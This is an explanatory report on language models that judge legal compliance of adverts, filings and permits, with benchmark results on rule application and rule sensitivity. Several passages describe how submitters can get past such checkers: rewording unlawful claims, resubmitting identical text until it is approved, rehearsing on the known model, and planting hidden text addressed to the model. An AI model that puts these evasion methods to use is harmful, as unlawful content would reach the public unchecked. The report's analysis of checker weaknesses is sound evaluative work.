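# Language models as judges of legal compliance when submitters try to pass

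## What does a language model do when it judges legal compliance?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue or answer the text it receives. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. In the past few years, regulators, city governments and firms have begun using language models to compare an advertisement, application or filing with a legal requirement and report whether it complies, a job that used to need a trained reader. Much of the appeal is that the models can check more documents than human staff could read. The ASA (Advertising Standards Authority), which regulates advertising in the UK, put 28 million ads through its AI monitoring software in 2024, ten times as many as the year before. In 2025 the total passed 60 million, according to ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*.

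### From an advert to a verdict

In an invented example, a lending platform invites the public to lend to property developers with an advert that reads, "Earn 9% a year. Every loan secured on UK property." Below this is a warning that lenders could lose all their money. Under the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, an advert for a risky investment like this must carry a risk warning in prescribed words, and the advert as a whole must be fair, clear and not misleading.

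Before publishing the advert, the website sends it to a language model. Software combines the website's instructions, the wording of the FCA's rules and the advert into one long text. The instructions are to review the promotion, name any breach, and finish with "approve" or "reject". The model generates its answer piece by piece. It might write that the warning is there in the right words, that nothing hides the risk, and that it finds no breach, then finish with "approve". The software reads the last word and the advert goes live. If the last word were "reject", the advert would go back to the platform with the model's reasons attached. The model generates those reasons the same way it generates the verdict, so a fluent reason is weak evidence of how the model reached the verdict.

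The *checker* is the model, its instructions and the software around it. The *submitter* is the person or firm whose content the checker judges and who gains from approval, in this case the platform. A submitter need not send anything in; the ASA's software, for example, collects ads from social media, search engines and websites on its own.

Lawyers call the FCA's first demand a *rule* because it sets a specific test, and the prescribed warning is either there or missing. A simple text search could handle most of it. "Not misleading" is a *standard*, which calls for evaluation, and language models offer something here that older software could not. US law on drug advertising also mixes the two. A summary by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, says an ad must include information on major side effects, and must also strike a fair balance between risks and benefits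 and avoid a misleading overall impression.

Now suppose that half of the platform's loans have no property behind them. The advert is then false and misleading, so it breaks the standard, but nothing in its wording shows this. The checker compared the advert's text with the text of the standard. It usually sees only what the submitter wrote, and it can't check the loan book unless someone gives it access. Its approval is therefore only a prediction, based on partial information, that the content is lawful.

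To score such predictions, a tester needs a *ground truth*, the answer treated as correct, which is usually an expert's label or an official decision. Two careful people will agree on whether a warning is present but may well disagree on whether an advert misleads, and then the checker's score depends partly on whose label the tester used. Once there is a ground truth, every verdict falls into one of four categories.

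| | Checker approves | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Content is lawful | Correct approval | False rejection: an honest submitter loses time or business |
| Content is unlawful | False approval: the public meets the unlawful content | Correct rejection |

The *false approval rate* is the share of unlawful submissions that the checker approves, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of lawful submissions that it rejects. An honest platform will complain about a false rejection the same day, but nobody complains about a false approval until the lenders have lost their money, and perhaps not even then.

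The *base rate*, the share of all submissions that are unlawful, matters as much as the error rates. In the trial that ASA's *Harnessing AI for good* describes, language models checked the text and images of almost 6,000 paid ads for alcohol and alcohol-free drinks against a whole section of the UK advertising code (an industry code, not a statute). About 96% of the ads were likely to comply, according to ASA's *Pulse report alcohol advertising*, which puts the base rate near 4%. Among ads for alcohol-free drinks, 48% could be breaking the rules, The Drinks Business reported. The 4% may be too low, because ASA experts reviewed the ads that the models flagged, and a non-compliant ad that the models passed would count as compliant unless somebody caught it another way.

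A hypothetical example shows why the base rate, the share of adverts that are unlawful, matters. Suppose a checker receives 1,000 adverts, 40 of them unlawful, and approves 10% of the unlawful ones and rejects 5% of the lawful ones. It then approves 4 unlawful adverts and rejects 48 lawful ones, so it is right 94.8% of the time. A program that approved every advert unread would be right 96% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless to a buyer here, and the two error rates have to be read separately. If the same checker judged a group in which 48% of adverts were unlawful, about 9% of the adverts it approved would be unlawful, compared with less than 0.5% in the first group. Later sections give real measurements of both error rates.

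### Advising, sorting and deciding

The damage a wrong verdict does depends on what happens next, and official bodies have given models different jobs. A model can *advise* a human reviewer, who reads the case and decides with the model's summary or opinion available. It can *sort*, going through every case and picking out the ones a human will look at. Or it can *decide alone*, as on the invented website, where the verdict takes effect without anyone reading the advert.

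The FCA's plans so far fall mostly into the first two. In a draft speech for the City of London's annual dinner on 22 October 2026, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, described AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) as possible assistants for casework. They could review cases, combine firms' returns with other intelligence, and flag gaps or worrying details for staff, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews*. Human specialists would still judge possible AI-driven market manipulation and risks to the wider financial system. The draft gave no timetable.

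Other FCA plans are further along. In its 2026/27 work programme, the FCA committed to using generative AI to review documents from firms. After tests that it called successful, it planned to start in supervision and in authorisations, the department that decides which firms may do regulated business, with its staff staying at the heart of decisions. In June, Rathi (2026) also suggested in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* that agentic AI could be a "first responder" in monitoring wholesale markets, where the FCA receives a billion rows of data a day. This AI would also be sorting, but it would sort market data rather than prose. In October, the FCA announced that it wanted to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more supervisory work and intervenes sooner (Law360, *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*). Keeping a person in charge of every decision makes it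 harder to intervene sooner, and speed is easier to measure than human control.

In US drug regulation, the model mainly advises. FDA staff have had a language-model tool called Elsa since June 2025. By that December, more than 70% of them were using it voluntarily, and the FDA was adding agents for work that included pre-market reviews, inspections and compliance. Pharmaphorum's *FDA doubles down on its push into AI* reports that the agency told the news site Stat the agents will not make regulatory decisions or replace human judgment. When version 4.0 came out in May 2026, the FDA stated that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs and analysis, as well as how staff use its output. It did not say how a reviewer can verify an analysis without redoing it. Elsa also helps identify high-priority targets for inspection, according to a January 2026 column in Clinical Leader.

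In September 2025, as the FDA sent thousands of warning letters to drug companies, it announced that it was already using AI and other tools to "surveil and review" their ads. It disclosed no prompts or methods, according to Mondaq's *HHS and FDA Attempt to Crackdown on Deceptive DTC Rx Drug Advertising*, so outsiders cannot tell which role the AI has.

The ASA's alcohol trial is the clearest documented case of sorting. The models applied Section 18 of the code, which covers alcohol, and marked "probable non-compliant content" for human review (quoted in RPC's *ASA publishes results of 'cutting-edge' trial using AI to monitor alcohol ads*). In the ASA's everyday monitoring, investigators also get organised lists of likely breaches and decide whether to act.

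Having a model flag cases for human review is more cautious than letting it decide alone for the cases it flags, but makes little difference for the rest. If no person reads an unflagged ad, the model has in effect approved it. A proposal by Björn Fastabend of BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, to run AI automatically on every incoming report has the same gap. His motto is "AI explores, BI verifies, humans decide", where BI (business intelligence) means conventional data analysis tools. XBRL International's *AI on autopilot* summarises his idea that a second "fact-check AI" could catch false alarms the first one makes up. But if the first AI wrongly passes a filing, it raises no alarm for the second to check.

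With building permits, the advice goes to the applicant. Austin, Texas, launched a tool called Pre-Check in September 2025 for some residential projects. It compares a plan with zoning limits on features such as lot size, height and distance from the boundary, nearly all of them rules in the narrow sense. The City of Austin tells applicants that the report is preliminary and that city staff make the final determination in the official review. Los Angeles has a tool from the same company, Archistar. It combines computer vision, machine learning and automated rulesets, according to Cal OES's *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*, so it may not involve a language model. It is still relevant here because applicants can see the result before they file.

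### What changes when submitters adapt

An *adaptive submitter* changes the content in response to what they know about the checker. Much of this is harmless, and some of it is what the checker is for. A homeowner who learns from Pre-Check that a wall is too close to the boundary, and moves the wall, has complied. *Compliance gaming*, by contrast, is changing a submission so that it passes while the content or the conduct behind it stays unlawful. If the checker had rejected the lending platform's advert for claiming that every loan is secured, the platform could have responded to the same feedback either by securing the loans or by changing the claim to "backed by carefully chosen property" and resubmitting.

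An accuracy figure from ordinary submissions becomes less reliable once the checker is in use, because it describes adverts that were not written with this checker in mind. In the earlier example of 1,000 adverts, the checker correctly rejected 36 of the 40 unlawful ones. If half of those 36 are reworded, remain equally unlawful, and pass, then 22 of the 40 have been approved. The false approval rate has risen from 10% to 55%, although the model has not changed. Overall accuracy has fallen only from 94.8% to 93%, so anyone watching that number would hardly notice. The base rate of unlawful adverts can also change, because firms that would never have submitted them to a human reviewer may start to submit if they hear that a certain phrasing passes.

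Submitters have begun to write with the model in mind. The law firm Fox Rothschild, for example, published *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes* and used the rest of the title to ask drug companies whether their filing is ready. This isn't improper, and a filing that a machine reads easily may be better for people too. How well submitters can do this depends on five things they may know or control.

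- The rule is nearly always public. Any drinks company can read Section 18 and test its own ads against it with a model of its own. The checker's instructions are more often secret, as with the FDA's review of drug ads.

- Sometimes the model is public knowledge too. The January column in Clinical Leader named Anthropic's Claude as the model behind Elsa. Such knowledge may not stay good for long: a March column in Clinical Leader (2026) cites a Politico report of 27 February that President Trump had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic. A company that knows the model can rehearse on something close to it, until the agency changes supplier. It can also try to address the model directly, as some people have done with hidden text in court filings.

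- Feedback ranges from silence, through a bare yes or no, to a full list of faults. Permit tools sit at the generous end, since they exist to tell applicants what is wrong. Under the pilot in City of Los Angeles' *City Launches Beta Testing of AI Tool to Further Expedite Palisades Rebuilding*, homeowners can check their plans against building and zoning rules before they formally apply.

- The number of attempts is up to whoever runs the checker, who can charge for each one, cap them or make people wait. Slides on Archistar for Los Angeles County promise to cut the technical reviews of a plan from three or more to one, with instant feedback before the first submission. That moves the retries to a stage where they cost the applicant very little.

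- Then there are the facts. The submitter decides what to disclose, within whatever the law compels, and the lending platform knows how many of its loans have property behind them. Even a checker with secret instructions, no feedback and a single attempt would still be reading the platform's own account of itself.

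## How accurately do language models apply legal rules to facts?

To apply a legal rule, a lawyer finds the rule that governs the case, reads its conditions and exceptions, matches them to the facts, and draws a conclusion. On the invented lending website, the operator did the first step by putting the FCA's rules into the checker's instructions. The model still has to work out which adverts need the risk warning, decide whether the submitted advert is one of them, look for the warning, and answer. It is hard to tell from overall accuracy which step failed, so it helps that the published tests start at different steps.

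According to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of language models, 118 of the 162 tasks in LegalBench, a collection from 2023, were about interpreting statutes, contracts and court language, so it mostly tested the second step.

### Finding the right law

Models still do badly when they have to find the law themselves. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen of the most capable models available on 413 open-ended questions about US law. The models could search for and read web pages and case law. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions. This measure is strict, since an answer can reach the right conclusion without being fully correct. But models that searched more or cost more to run were no more accurate, so longer searches would not obviously improve accuracy.

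*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) compared cases governed by the new version of a statute with cases governed by the old one. All nine model set-ups in its main test scored above 70% on the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. The gap persisted in the newer GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, and extra effort did not reliably close it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.6% on old-law cases at low effort and 32.9% at maximum effort. A regulator could easily face this problem when looking into an advert that ran before a rule changed. An operator can avoid most of it by supplying the text of the right version of the rule.

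### Exceptions to exceptions

Language models apply simple rules almost perfectly when given the right text, but they find it harder to apply exceptions that have their own exceptions. The most detailed evidence comes from *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026). All three authors work for Aethis, which sells a rival system that uses conventional software to apply the rules, so they gain if language models look unreliable. However, they published their scenarios and results, and they withdrew one of their earlier findings against a model when they could not reproduce it.

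The test contains 225 scenarios in four domains. Two cover real requirements for British citizenship: knowledge of life in the UK (56 scenarios) and English language (43). The third is a made-up Spacecraft Crew Certification Act (68), and the fourth is a mock insurance policy for construction projects (58). The models received the full legal text, plus the facts as labelled values such as an age or a number of flight hours, so they only had to read the conditions and combine them, without finding the law or extracting facts from prose.

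Every frontier model in the test got all the citizenship scenarios right. Applicants can meet the citizenship requirements in any one of several ways, such as passing a test, being 65 or over, or having a medical exemption. But GPT-5-nano, which is in the lowest price tier, got only 21 of the 43 English-language scenarios right.

The spacecraft statute is harder because its rule has the form "required unless B, unless C". Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours or more is exempt whatever their age and whatever the mission. Put as a formula, an applicant meets the requirement if

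(hours ≥ 500 and licence) or (age ≥ 60 and not orbital) or (hours ≥ 1,000).

One applicant is 59 and has exactly 1,000 hours but no licence. The applicant fails the ordinary route, which requires a licence, and misses the age exemption by a year, so whether the mission is orbital doesn't matter. But the veterans' exemption depends only on hours, and 1,000 is enough, so the applicant meets the requirement. The table shows the same reasoning for two more people, the second of them invented for comparison.

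| Applicant | 500 hours and a licence? | 60 or over and not orbital? | 1,000 hours? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 59, 1,000 hours, no licence | No | No | Yes | Meets the requirement |
| Aged 60, 999 hours, licence, orbital mission | Yes | No | No | Meets the requirement |
| Aged 59, 999 hours, no licence | No | No | No | Does not meet it |

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 refused the first two applicants every time. The second refusal is odder because that applicant satisfies the ordinary rule and needs no exemption. Across the spacecraft section, the model got 61 of 68 scenarios right, and all seven errors were wrongful refusals. Simpson and colleagues ran those seven scenarios ten times each and got no correct answers in the 70 trials. Asking the model several times and taking the majority answer, a common precaution, would have produced the same wrong answers and made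 them look better supported.

Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 of the 68 scenarios to target weaknesses they had already seen in models, so the score of 61 out of 68 isn't an estimate of how the model would do on ordinary applications. In April, the model available under the same name scored 67 with the same prompt, although nobody had announced a change. GPT-5.4 had already scored 68 in March, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in April, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60.

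So the best models can now handle three levels of exception. The construction policy has five levels. It covers damage that a defective part causes to other property, but excludes damage done only to reach the defect. For projects worth £100 million or more, it restores cover for this access damage unless the defect was in the design. That last exclusion no longer applies once the project's value reaches £500 million. By April, GPT-5.4 and both Opus models answered all 74 scenarios correctly on an enlarged version of this test.

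Simpson and colleagues then wrote 20 harder scenarios. Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got 19 each. GPT-5.4 got all 20 right when set to work through each case before answering, which it did not do by default. The other three runs all wrongly approved the same claim, for damage done to reach a defect on a £200 million project. The clause for large projects seemed to cover the claim, but it had already failed an earlier condition. Opus 4.7's other error involved a project worth £499 million, just below a threshold.

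Twenty scenarios are too few to rank the models. There is also some doubt about the expected answers for the construction policy, because the lead author, who is not a lawyer, wrote them and no insurance professional had checked them. The policy text does describe the gap that defeated the £200 million claim. But the clause is complicated, and three runs out of four disagreed with the lead author's reading of it, so an insurance lawyer's opinion would be useful.

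### A repair that let in worse errors

To reduce wrongful refusals by Opus 4.6, Simpson and colleagues wrote a new prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful refusals fell from 7 to 4, but wrongful approvals rose from 0 to 20, and the total score dropped from 61 to 44 out of 68. The model now approved people with 499 flight hours, people whose medical certificates had expired, and people over 60 on orbital missions. A second run produced the same totals with a slightly different set of failures.

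The instruction was legally accurate. It seems to have worked as a general push towards finding exemptions, whether or not the facts supported one.

This was one prompt, and its effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.4 got only one scenario wrong with it. Simpson and colleagues planned to try three more prompts, one of them with worked examples, but had not run them by July, so better instructions might still help. Since complaints come mainly from people wrongly refused, an operator who edits the prompt until the complaints stop could make the same trade, 20 wrongful approvals for 3 fewer wrongful refusals, and think the checker had improved.

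Even the layout of a prompt can reduce accuracy in this way. In one LegalBench task, the model has to decide whether a contract clause is a promise not to sue, or not to challenge the other side's rights. When given LegalBench's standard prompt, which includes a few solved examples, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 304 of 308 clauses, although "yes" was correct for only about half. On the 154 clauses that Simpson and colleagues had set aside for the final test, it was right 53.9% of the time with the examples and 92.9% without them.

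### Sums and real cases

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test of the last three steps. Its 6,232 tasks cover US federal tax, airline baggage charges, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model gets the relevant rules and a short account of the facts. It then either answers directly or translates both into a program in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. Running the program gives the answer.

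Dou and colleagues report results for a small set of hard cases in each area. For each method, the table gives the best score among eight general-purpose models. The first two rows show the percentage of answers correct to within a dollar. The other rows use macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the two possible answers, so a model can't do well just by repeating the more common one.

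| Task | Hard cases | Best direct answers | Best answers by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate federal tax owed | 35 | 41.2% | 44.4% |
| Calculate an airline baggage fee | 80 | 37.8% | 90.8% |
| Say whether a claim about someone's tax is right | 30 | 70.0 | 52.7 |
| Decide an immigration appeal | 28 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Answer a question on state housing law | 78 | 32.1 | 46.8 |

Random guessing would score about 50 on a yes-or-no task, so the housing results are no better than chance. The length of the legal text alone doesn't explain this, since the tax statute runs to about 6,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read), while the hard housing questions came with fewer than 600 on average. Writing a program greatly improved the baggage results, but only for models that had seen examples first. OpenAI's o3 scored 90.8% with examples and 18.5% without. On the yes-or-no tax and immigration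 questions, the best direct answers scored higher than the best programs. Many of the programs ran without errors but gave the wrong answer.

These scores understate what models can do now. Dou and colleagues picked the cases for difficulty, and the newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The samples are also small, so the 44.4% could plausibly be anything from about 29% to 60%. The table is better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how today's best models would score.

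The immigration cases come closest to the work of a real agency, because the ground truth is what US officials decided on appeal. Their written decisions revealed the result, so Dou and colleagues had GPT-5-mini draft a version containing only the facts, which people then revised. The model therefore sees facts that an official had already chosen to record. Simpson and colleagues went further and supplied the facts as a list of values. Neither test does much to measure the third step, matching the conditions to the facts, as a checker must do it. A checker reading the lending platform's advert has to notice for itself that "Every loan secured on UK property" is a factual claim that matters.

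### When competent lawyers disagree

The questions so far have each had an answer that a careful reader could defend as correct, but questions about a standard such as "not misleading" often don't. To test models on questions that divide experts, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed, and then asked three models who should win.

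Researchers asked each model each question 20 times in identical words, with the models' settings fixed to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 contradicted itself at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently from one run to the next. In a free-speech case, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction on advertising went further than necessary, and the models' findings on that point varied.

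GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%, all close to chance. These rates are weaker evidence of poor performance than they seem, because the judges had split and the summaries were meant to make both sides equally strong. The models agreed with one another much more often, between 70% and 79% of the time. The summaries may have favoured one side, or similar training may have given the models similar tendencies. If training is the reason, a second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems that the first is correct.

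Submitters can also exploit a compliance checker's inconsistency by resubmitting the same text. If a checker approves a certain unlawful advert in 6 runs out of 20, a submitter who sends it in three times unchanged has about a 66% chance of at least one approval.

Two limits apply before carrying these figures over to compliance work. The models date from late 2024. And, as *Prompting from the bench* (2025) notes, deciding who should win an appeal means taking account of every issue in the case, which is a bigger job than settling what one phrase means. Narrow questions have produced instability too, though. Carissa Chen put 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries, and found the answers inconsistent over time, according to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*

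Two models can also consistently give opposite answers to the same question. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on the old controversy over whether someone should break a contract when a better deal turns up and damages would fully compensate the other side. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 advised breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. An agency that chose either model would be taking a side in that controversy, perhaps without knowing it.

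### A judge that follows the rule book

When the law points to an answer, models now follow it more faithfully than judges do, at least in experiments. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the decision under appeal. Sympathy swayed the judges, but GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done. None of the prompts they tried made GPT-4o behave more like a judge.

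*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) follows up an earlier study of a war-crimes appeal with a more ordinary case, a car accident. A passenger's pain and lost enjoyment of life are valued at $750,000, and the court must decide which state's law applies. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska has no cap. In some versions of the case, the court sits in Wyoming and must apply a rule that selects the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it sits in South Dakota and applies a standard that selects the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which here is the state where both people live. The place of the accident and which party deserves more sympathy also vary, for a total of eight versions.

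GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the legally correct answer every time, under both the rule and the standard. The 61 federal judges in the original experiment were right 52% of the time, in a case with only two possible answers. Older models that don't reason step by step before answering did slightly worse than the judges.

The gap is real, but "correct" here means the answer the experiment's designers had in mind. As Posner and Saran point out, a standard leaves room for discretion, and some of the judges' "errors" may have been legitimate uses of it. The South Dakota standard was also easy for a model to apply, because precedent had reduced it to a question about where people live. Few standards in advertising law are so settled. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the instability on split appeals, where the law gave no clear answer. Newer models might be steadier on split appeals too,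 but an experiment with a settled answer can't show whether they are.

Posner himself doubts that such consistency makes a good judge. In an April 2026 lecture, he said that law students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*). This objection applies less to a compliance checker. A homeowner applying for a building permit mostly wants the height limit applied as it was next door, and does not need the checker to have a judge's sense of who deserves to win.

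### Which rules still cause errors

The best models now reliably apply a given rule when its conditions are clear, the facts are supplied, and any exemptions are simple alternatives. They also classify single clauses well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored between 84% and 100% on six LegalBench tasks, most of this kind, that Simpson and colleagues picked at random.

Errors are concentrated in verdicts that depend on combining several conditions. Under US evidence law, for example, hearsay is roughly a statement made outside court that someone offers in court to prove that what it asserts is true, and every part of that definition has to hold. On 47 hearsay questions, Sonnet 4.6 scored 74.5%, Opus 4.7 scored 83.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 85.1%. When Sonnet only read the facts and conventional software combined the conditions, its accuracy on a larger set of 94 questions rose from 76.6% to 90.4%,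 which means much of its difficulty was in combining them. Opus gained only about three points from the same change, so the weakness may be fading as models improve. Exceptions that cancel other exceptions, figures just short of a threshold and long calculations cause similar difficulty. Open standards, such as what counts as misleading, pose a different problem because more careful logic won't settle them.

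Little is known about how often such rules turn up in real filings or how often official checkers get them wrong. "We know surprisingly little about the performance of legal AI systems," the law professor Daniel Ho says in Stanford HAI's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (2026), which attributes this partly to expensive tests and confidential data. For *LEXRUBRIC* (2026), for example, Chen, Li and colleagues spent about $154,000 having legal experts write model answers and marking criteria for 872 questions on Chinese law, and kept 649 of them.

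For the lending platform's advert, these results suggest that the checker is most reliable when it checks for the prescribed warning. If the rules exempted some adverts from the warning and then made exceptions to that exemption, an operator would have good reason to test those cases one by one. Repeated runs or different models are most likely to give different answers on whether the advert as a whole is misleading.

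## Does the verdict depend on the rule the model was given?

A model checking adverts could reject an unlawful one without applying the rule in its instructions. It may reject the advert because it looks suspicious, or because it conflicts with the law as the model learned it in training, regardless of the rule text the operator supplies.

A checker can often identify the violating case from surface features of the text alone. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OmniCompliance, a set of cases based on enforcement texts in areas such as privacy, finance and platform policy. The researchers removed each case's stated outcome, then applied a measure of positive and negative tone fitted on film reviews. Given one violating and one compliant case from the same area, the measure identified the violating one about 91% of the time. A program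 that only counted words was right about 90% of the time, and 93% after the researchers deleted the rule.

Judging a case by its tone is harmless as long as unlawful cases sound unlawful. But the lending platform writes its own advert and can adopt the tone of a careful firm. It can then get a different verdict without securing one more loan, whereas if the model applied the rule, the platform would have to change the facts the rule covers or lie about them. A separate danger is that the model may rely on its memory of the law, which can change after training ends.

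### Deleting, swapping and reversing the rule

*Verdict Without the Rule* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the rule matters by changing only the rule in the prompt. The study used about 3,900 OmniCompliance cases from 20 domains, roughly half of them violations. Each prompt contained a rule and a scenario, and asked the model to answer in one word whether the scenario complied with the stated rule.

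The researchers then asked again with the rule deleted, with a rule from another domain in its place, and with the rule reversed by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They could reverse only rules that contained "must" or "shall".

*Rule sensitivity* is the share of these altered prompts on which the model's verdict differs from its original verdict. For a case *d*, a rule *R* and an altered rule *R′*, each comparison scores 1 if V(*d*, *R*) ≠ V(*d*, *R′*) and 0 otherwise, and sensitivity is the average score. The measure compares the model's verdicts with each other, so it requires no ground truth, but it can't show whether a changed verdict was correct.

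All figures in the table are percentages. The last row shows a guard model, a model trained to screen text for harmful content.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdicts changed: deleted | Swapped | Reversed | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9 | 87.5 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9 | 91.4 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 90.7 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 9.4 |
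| Mistral-7B | 90.3 | 91.6 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 8.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 51.1 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Deleting the rule cost the four general-purpose models at most 3.4 points of accuracy, and two of them did slightly better without it.

Even a perfect checker would not score 100% on sensitivity. When an unrelated rule replaces the original, violating cases should become compliant and compliant cases should stay compliant, so about half of the verdicts should change if the cases are evenly split between the two. The general-purpose models changed 8% to 12% of their verdicts. Reversing an obligation should change more verdicts than that swap, but the models changed 6% to 14%.

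All five models are small or mid-sized, have open weights (anyone can download them) and date from 2024. The results provide little direct evidence about the strongest models now on sale.

### How often the rule was needed

Low sensitivity to the rule may be harmless, because the facts often settle the answer. A model hardly needs the text of the law to flag a hospital that sells patient records to an advertiser. Sadhu and colleagues therefore picked out the cases that each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. These made up 2% to 5% of the total, or 94 to 187 cases per general-purpose model. Swapping in an unrelated rule changed 73% to 78% of the verdicts on these cases, and the researchers conclude that models track the rule closely when it matters.

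That conclusion is only partly supported. In these cases, removing the right rule had already changed the verdict, so it isn't surprising that substituting a wrong rule often changed it again. Chance alone, given how often the model gave each answer, would have changed 67% to 72% of verdicts, and only Llama-3.1-8B clearly exceeded that. Reversing the obligation is a better test of whether the model took in what the rule required, and it changed only 33% to 52% of verdicts, on 31 to 53 cases per model. Only six cases needed the rule for all four models, so whether a case needed its rule depended heavily on the model.

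The experiment may also have made the models look worse than they are, because the prompt cut each rule off after 300 characters. That is a sentence or two of legal text, so the clause that decided the case may have been missing. The researchers also tried a prompt with the full rule and an instruction to copy out the most relevant clause before answering. On the cases that had seemed least sensitive to the rule, no model improved significantly and Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.8 points. But if the facts already settled those cases, a better prompt could not have helped much.

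Sensitivity also depends on the material, so an operator can't assume that a figure from one kind of document will hold for another. Llama-3.3-70B's sensitivity rose from 8.1% to 25.5% on two sets of LegalBench tasks and to 31.8% on confidentiality agreements, where the task was to decide whether a contract excerpt supported a given statement. Its accuracy on the LegalBench tasks was 49.7%, no better than guessing, so some of the changes there may be noise. Its accuracy on the agreements was 78.6%.

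### Cases that only the rule can decide

A cleaner test leaves out cases that can be decided from the facts alone. For *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, the researchers wrote 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios. In one set, the rules let a bank make simplified checks on a dormant account if its balance is below a limit. Both scenarios describe a dormant account holding $2,500.

| | Retail account, $2,500 | Institutional account, $2,500 |
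|---|---|---|
| Limit is $1,000 for retail, $5,000 for institutional | Violation | Complies |
| Limit is $5,000 for retail, $1,000 for institutional | Complies | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once with each answer, so neither tone nor memory of a real limit helps the model. It has to find the account type, look up its limit and compare two numbers. A model guessing at random would get all four cells right one time in sixteen.

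When Llama-3.1-8B had to answer at once, it did not get all four cells right in any of the 200 sets. When it could reason step by step first, it got all four right 74.4% of the time on a sample of 40 sets, though the true figure could plausibly be from 59% to 85%, and the researchers tried only one such prompt. The same model changed 7% of its verdicts in the deletion, swap and reversal tests, where it also had to answer in one word, so the format probably caused some of that low sensitivity. An operator who asks for bare verdicts to save time and money may get a checker that hardly uses the rule.

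Even when a model reasons step by step, its verdict may not depend on the rule it was given. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, had seven open-weight models reason step by step and name the legal authority they relied on. Depending on the model and the task, they named the right one in 67% to 100% of answers. In the part on confidentiality agreements, six of the models judged the same contract against two different obligations. The right answer differed between the two obligations in 12 cases, and each model changed its verdict in only six to eight of them. Twelve cases is a very small sample, and newer commercial models may do better than the ones tested, which had between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

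*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports a larger test with similar results. It tested Latent Policy Guard, a guard model designed to follow whatever policy the operator supplies. The model pointed to the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, only 7.1% of 182 "unsafe" verdicts changed. A human reviewer who sees the correct clause in a checker's reasons therefore has little evidence that the clause decided the verdict.

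All three papers come from the same research group, Lexsi Labs, and share a first author, Sadhu, so they support one another less than three independent studies would.

### Guard models that approve almost everything

Companies mostly use guard models to screen users' messages to a chatbot and its replies. These models are fast and cheap to run, so a firm might also use one to check compliance. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Llama Guard 3 answered "compliant" about 98.5% of the time. Since roughly half of the cases were violations and the model was right on 51.1%, its false approval rate must have been around 97%. Its rule sensitivity was tiny because it nearly always gave the same answer, whatever the rule.

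The test was unfair to Llama Guard 3, which was trained to recognise 14 kinds of harmful content, such as violent crime. The researchers replaced the list of these in its prompt with a regulation. But other guards also did badly. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that five guard models trained on harmful content, run at their normal settings on OmniCompliance, caught between 6% and 21% of violations and approved the rest.

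Much of this comes from the guard's cut-off, the score above which it flags something. Its developers chose that cut-off with harmful content in mind. When the researchers set a new one using compliance cases, WildGuard's F1 rose from 0.11 to 0.70. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a guard catches more violations with fewer false alarms.

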